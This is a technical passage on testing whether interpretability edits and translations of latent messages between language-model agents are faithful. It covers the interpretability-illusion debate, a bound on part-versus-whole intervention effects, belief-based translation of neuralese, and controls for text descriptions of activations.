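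With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, a swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves out the third value, changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2\times2 + 1 = 5$, as if the source input had replaced the base input. The swap takes the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first value and transfers it to the dormant second one. An adapter that maps long vectors to shorter ones also has directions that cannot affect its output, so a swap in a latent message could work the same way.

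Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 on sentences where one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference disappeared on average. Patching along a learned direction in one feed-forward layer scored 46.7%, but replacing the layer's whole activation scored −8%, so it did not reduce the preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that could affect the layer's output, the score fell to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main stream of hidden states scored 140.7%, and still scored 127.5% after the same change. They regard this direction as faithful to the model's computation.

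In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that the correct direction in the tiny network, $(0, 0, 1)$, also fails the test. The part of this direction that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap with this vector keeps only 20% of the effect.

This objection is sound for the toy example, but the result depends on scaling. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40%, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Rescaling both parts to length 1, as a swap along a subspace requires, makes them the same vector, and each then reproduces the full effect. Either way, the test cannot distinguish a faithful direction from a misleading one in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation of the hidden values would exchange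 the roles of the two directions. The evidence from GPT-2 must be judged separately from the toy example.

The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the model's preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts, and such a direction may do nothing except return the source's answer. The same criticism applies to latent messages, so a learned edit has to work on examples, and preferably objects, that were absent from its training.

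Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a comparison that does not depend on settling the argument. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states, and $w$ the gradient of the model's preference between two answers. For small changes, swapping the whole state shifts the preference by $w^\top\Delta$, and swapping along a unit vector $v$ shifts it by $(w^\top v)(v^\top\Delta)$. Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these parts add up to the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the answer back. The largest possible ratio of part to whole is

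$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$. In the tiny network, some direction has 2.1 times the effect of a full swap. At 79.7°, the median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured just before the output in tasks with two possible answers, the ratio is 3.3.

Whether a learned direction gets near this maximum depends on how it is trained. Distributed alignment search commonly uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the push towards the target gets stronger. In tests on fourteen models, switching to a loss that trains the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess. In one sentence given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole state at the word "cherished" had 10% of the effect of replacing the whole input, while a learned direction at the same place had 86%. Freezing the model's attention pattern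 removed nearly nine tenths of the learned effect, so the direction worked mainly by redirecting attention.

The natural reference for an edit to a latent message is the whole message that the sender produces after one of its facts changes. If this message has no effect on the receiver but an edit along a learned direction does, the edit is a way to control the receiver, but it isn't evidence that the receiver normally uses the fact. If both have an effect but the edit's is larger, the excess reflects the edit more than the message. The comparison measures only the size of the effect, so it can't show that a direction with a modest effect is the right one.

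### Meaning as the belief a message induces

All these edits need a variable that the investigator has named. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, define what a message means without one. They trained agents to play cooperative games by exchanging vectors of 64 numbers. On their account, two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. If $x_a$ is what the sender observes and $x_b$ is what the listener observes, the belief that message $z$ induces is

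$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a} p(z \mid x'_a)\,p(x'_a, x_b)}.$$

A vector's English translation is the phrase that induces the belief closest to the one the vector induces, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the contexts where the two might occur.

They considered defining a message's meaning by the action it causes, but chose the belief it gives the listener instead, because of cases like this one. The sender has to tell the listener about a large hexagon, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The listener's language has only two words. "Many" covers the hexagon and a small many-sided shape, while "few" covers only a third shape, which is large. Hearing "few" would make the listener pull the right lever but believe something false about the shape. "Many" is the accurate translation, although it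 leaves the size uncertain.

Translating by belief still limits the loss in performance. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the listener chooses the best action given its beliefs, a divergence of at most $D$ lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. The bound is loose because a divergence of only 0.02 allows a loss of 0.2, and a divergence of 0.5 allows a loss of 1, the largest possible.

The formula needs to be applied carefully to language models. Andreas and colleagues added noise to their agents' messages, so several situations could produce the same vector. Without noise, an ideal listener could identify the input from almost any message, even one from the random-number sender described earlier. Measuring the actual receiver's beliefs is more useful. The investigator gives the receiver the message, asks where the egg is, and records the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

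Suppose the receiver gives the fridge and the cabinet equal probability without a message, and 90% and 10% with one. A sentence that places the egg in the fridge moves the same receiver to 95% and 5%. The divergence from the receiver's belief after the message to its belief after the sentence is 0.02, so the sentence is a good translation for this question. A sentence that moves the receiver to 20% and 80% has a divergence of 1.15. Mismatched messages should go through the same procedure, because the receiver might favour the fridge after any message.

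Results from a driving game show that task success can be a misleading test of translation. Two cars that couldn't see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. A simulated human listener had to decide which of two situations a message came from. It was right 57% of the time with translated messages and 50% with random phrases, while the agents themselves were right 85% of the time with the original vectors. When agents received translations of recorded human messages, they completed 67% of games, compared with 71% for two trained agents using their own vectors. Agents given random translations still completed 64%, so most games evidently did not depend on an accurate translation.

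### Descriptions of activations in text

Newer tools produce longer descriptions. Some insert a hidden state into a language model's input and prompt the model to describe it, and others train a model to answer questions about activations. A probe can only test for a variable chosen in advance, but these descriptions may include something the investigator had not considered, such as that a sender's plan assumes the fridge is locked. The tools are therefore a good source of hypotheses to test with a targeted edit.

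A fluent description may reflect the describing model more than the message. A model that ignored its input and always wrote that the agent should put an object somewhere would be right about most ALFWorld chores. Even an accurate description may be about something the receiver does not use. In a 2023 assessment of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, cited by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that neurons whose activity closely tracked a concept sometimes had little or no effect on predictions where the concept mattered.

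The investigator applies the controls from other tests to text descriptions of the messages. A model describes matched and mismatched messages without being told which is which, and the investigator checks whether a reader can pair each description with the right task more often than by chance. A second model gets the sender's prompt but no activation, to measure how much it can guess from the prompt alone. Next, the investigator changes one fact in the sender's input and checks that the description changes only in that respect. Finally, the investigator edits the message itself. For example, if the description mentions a locked fridge, the investigator edits the message so that the fridge is open and checks whether the receiver stops looking for a key.
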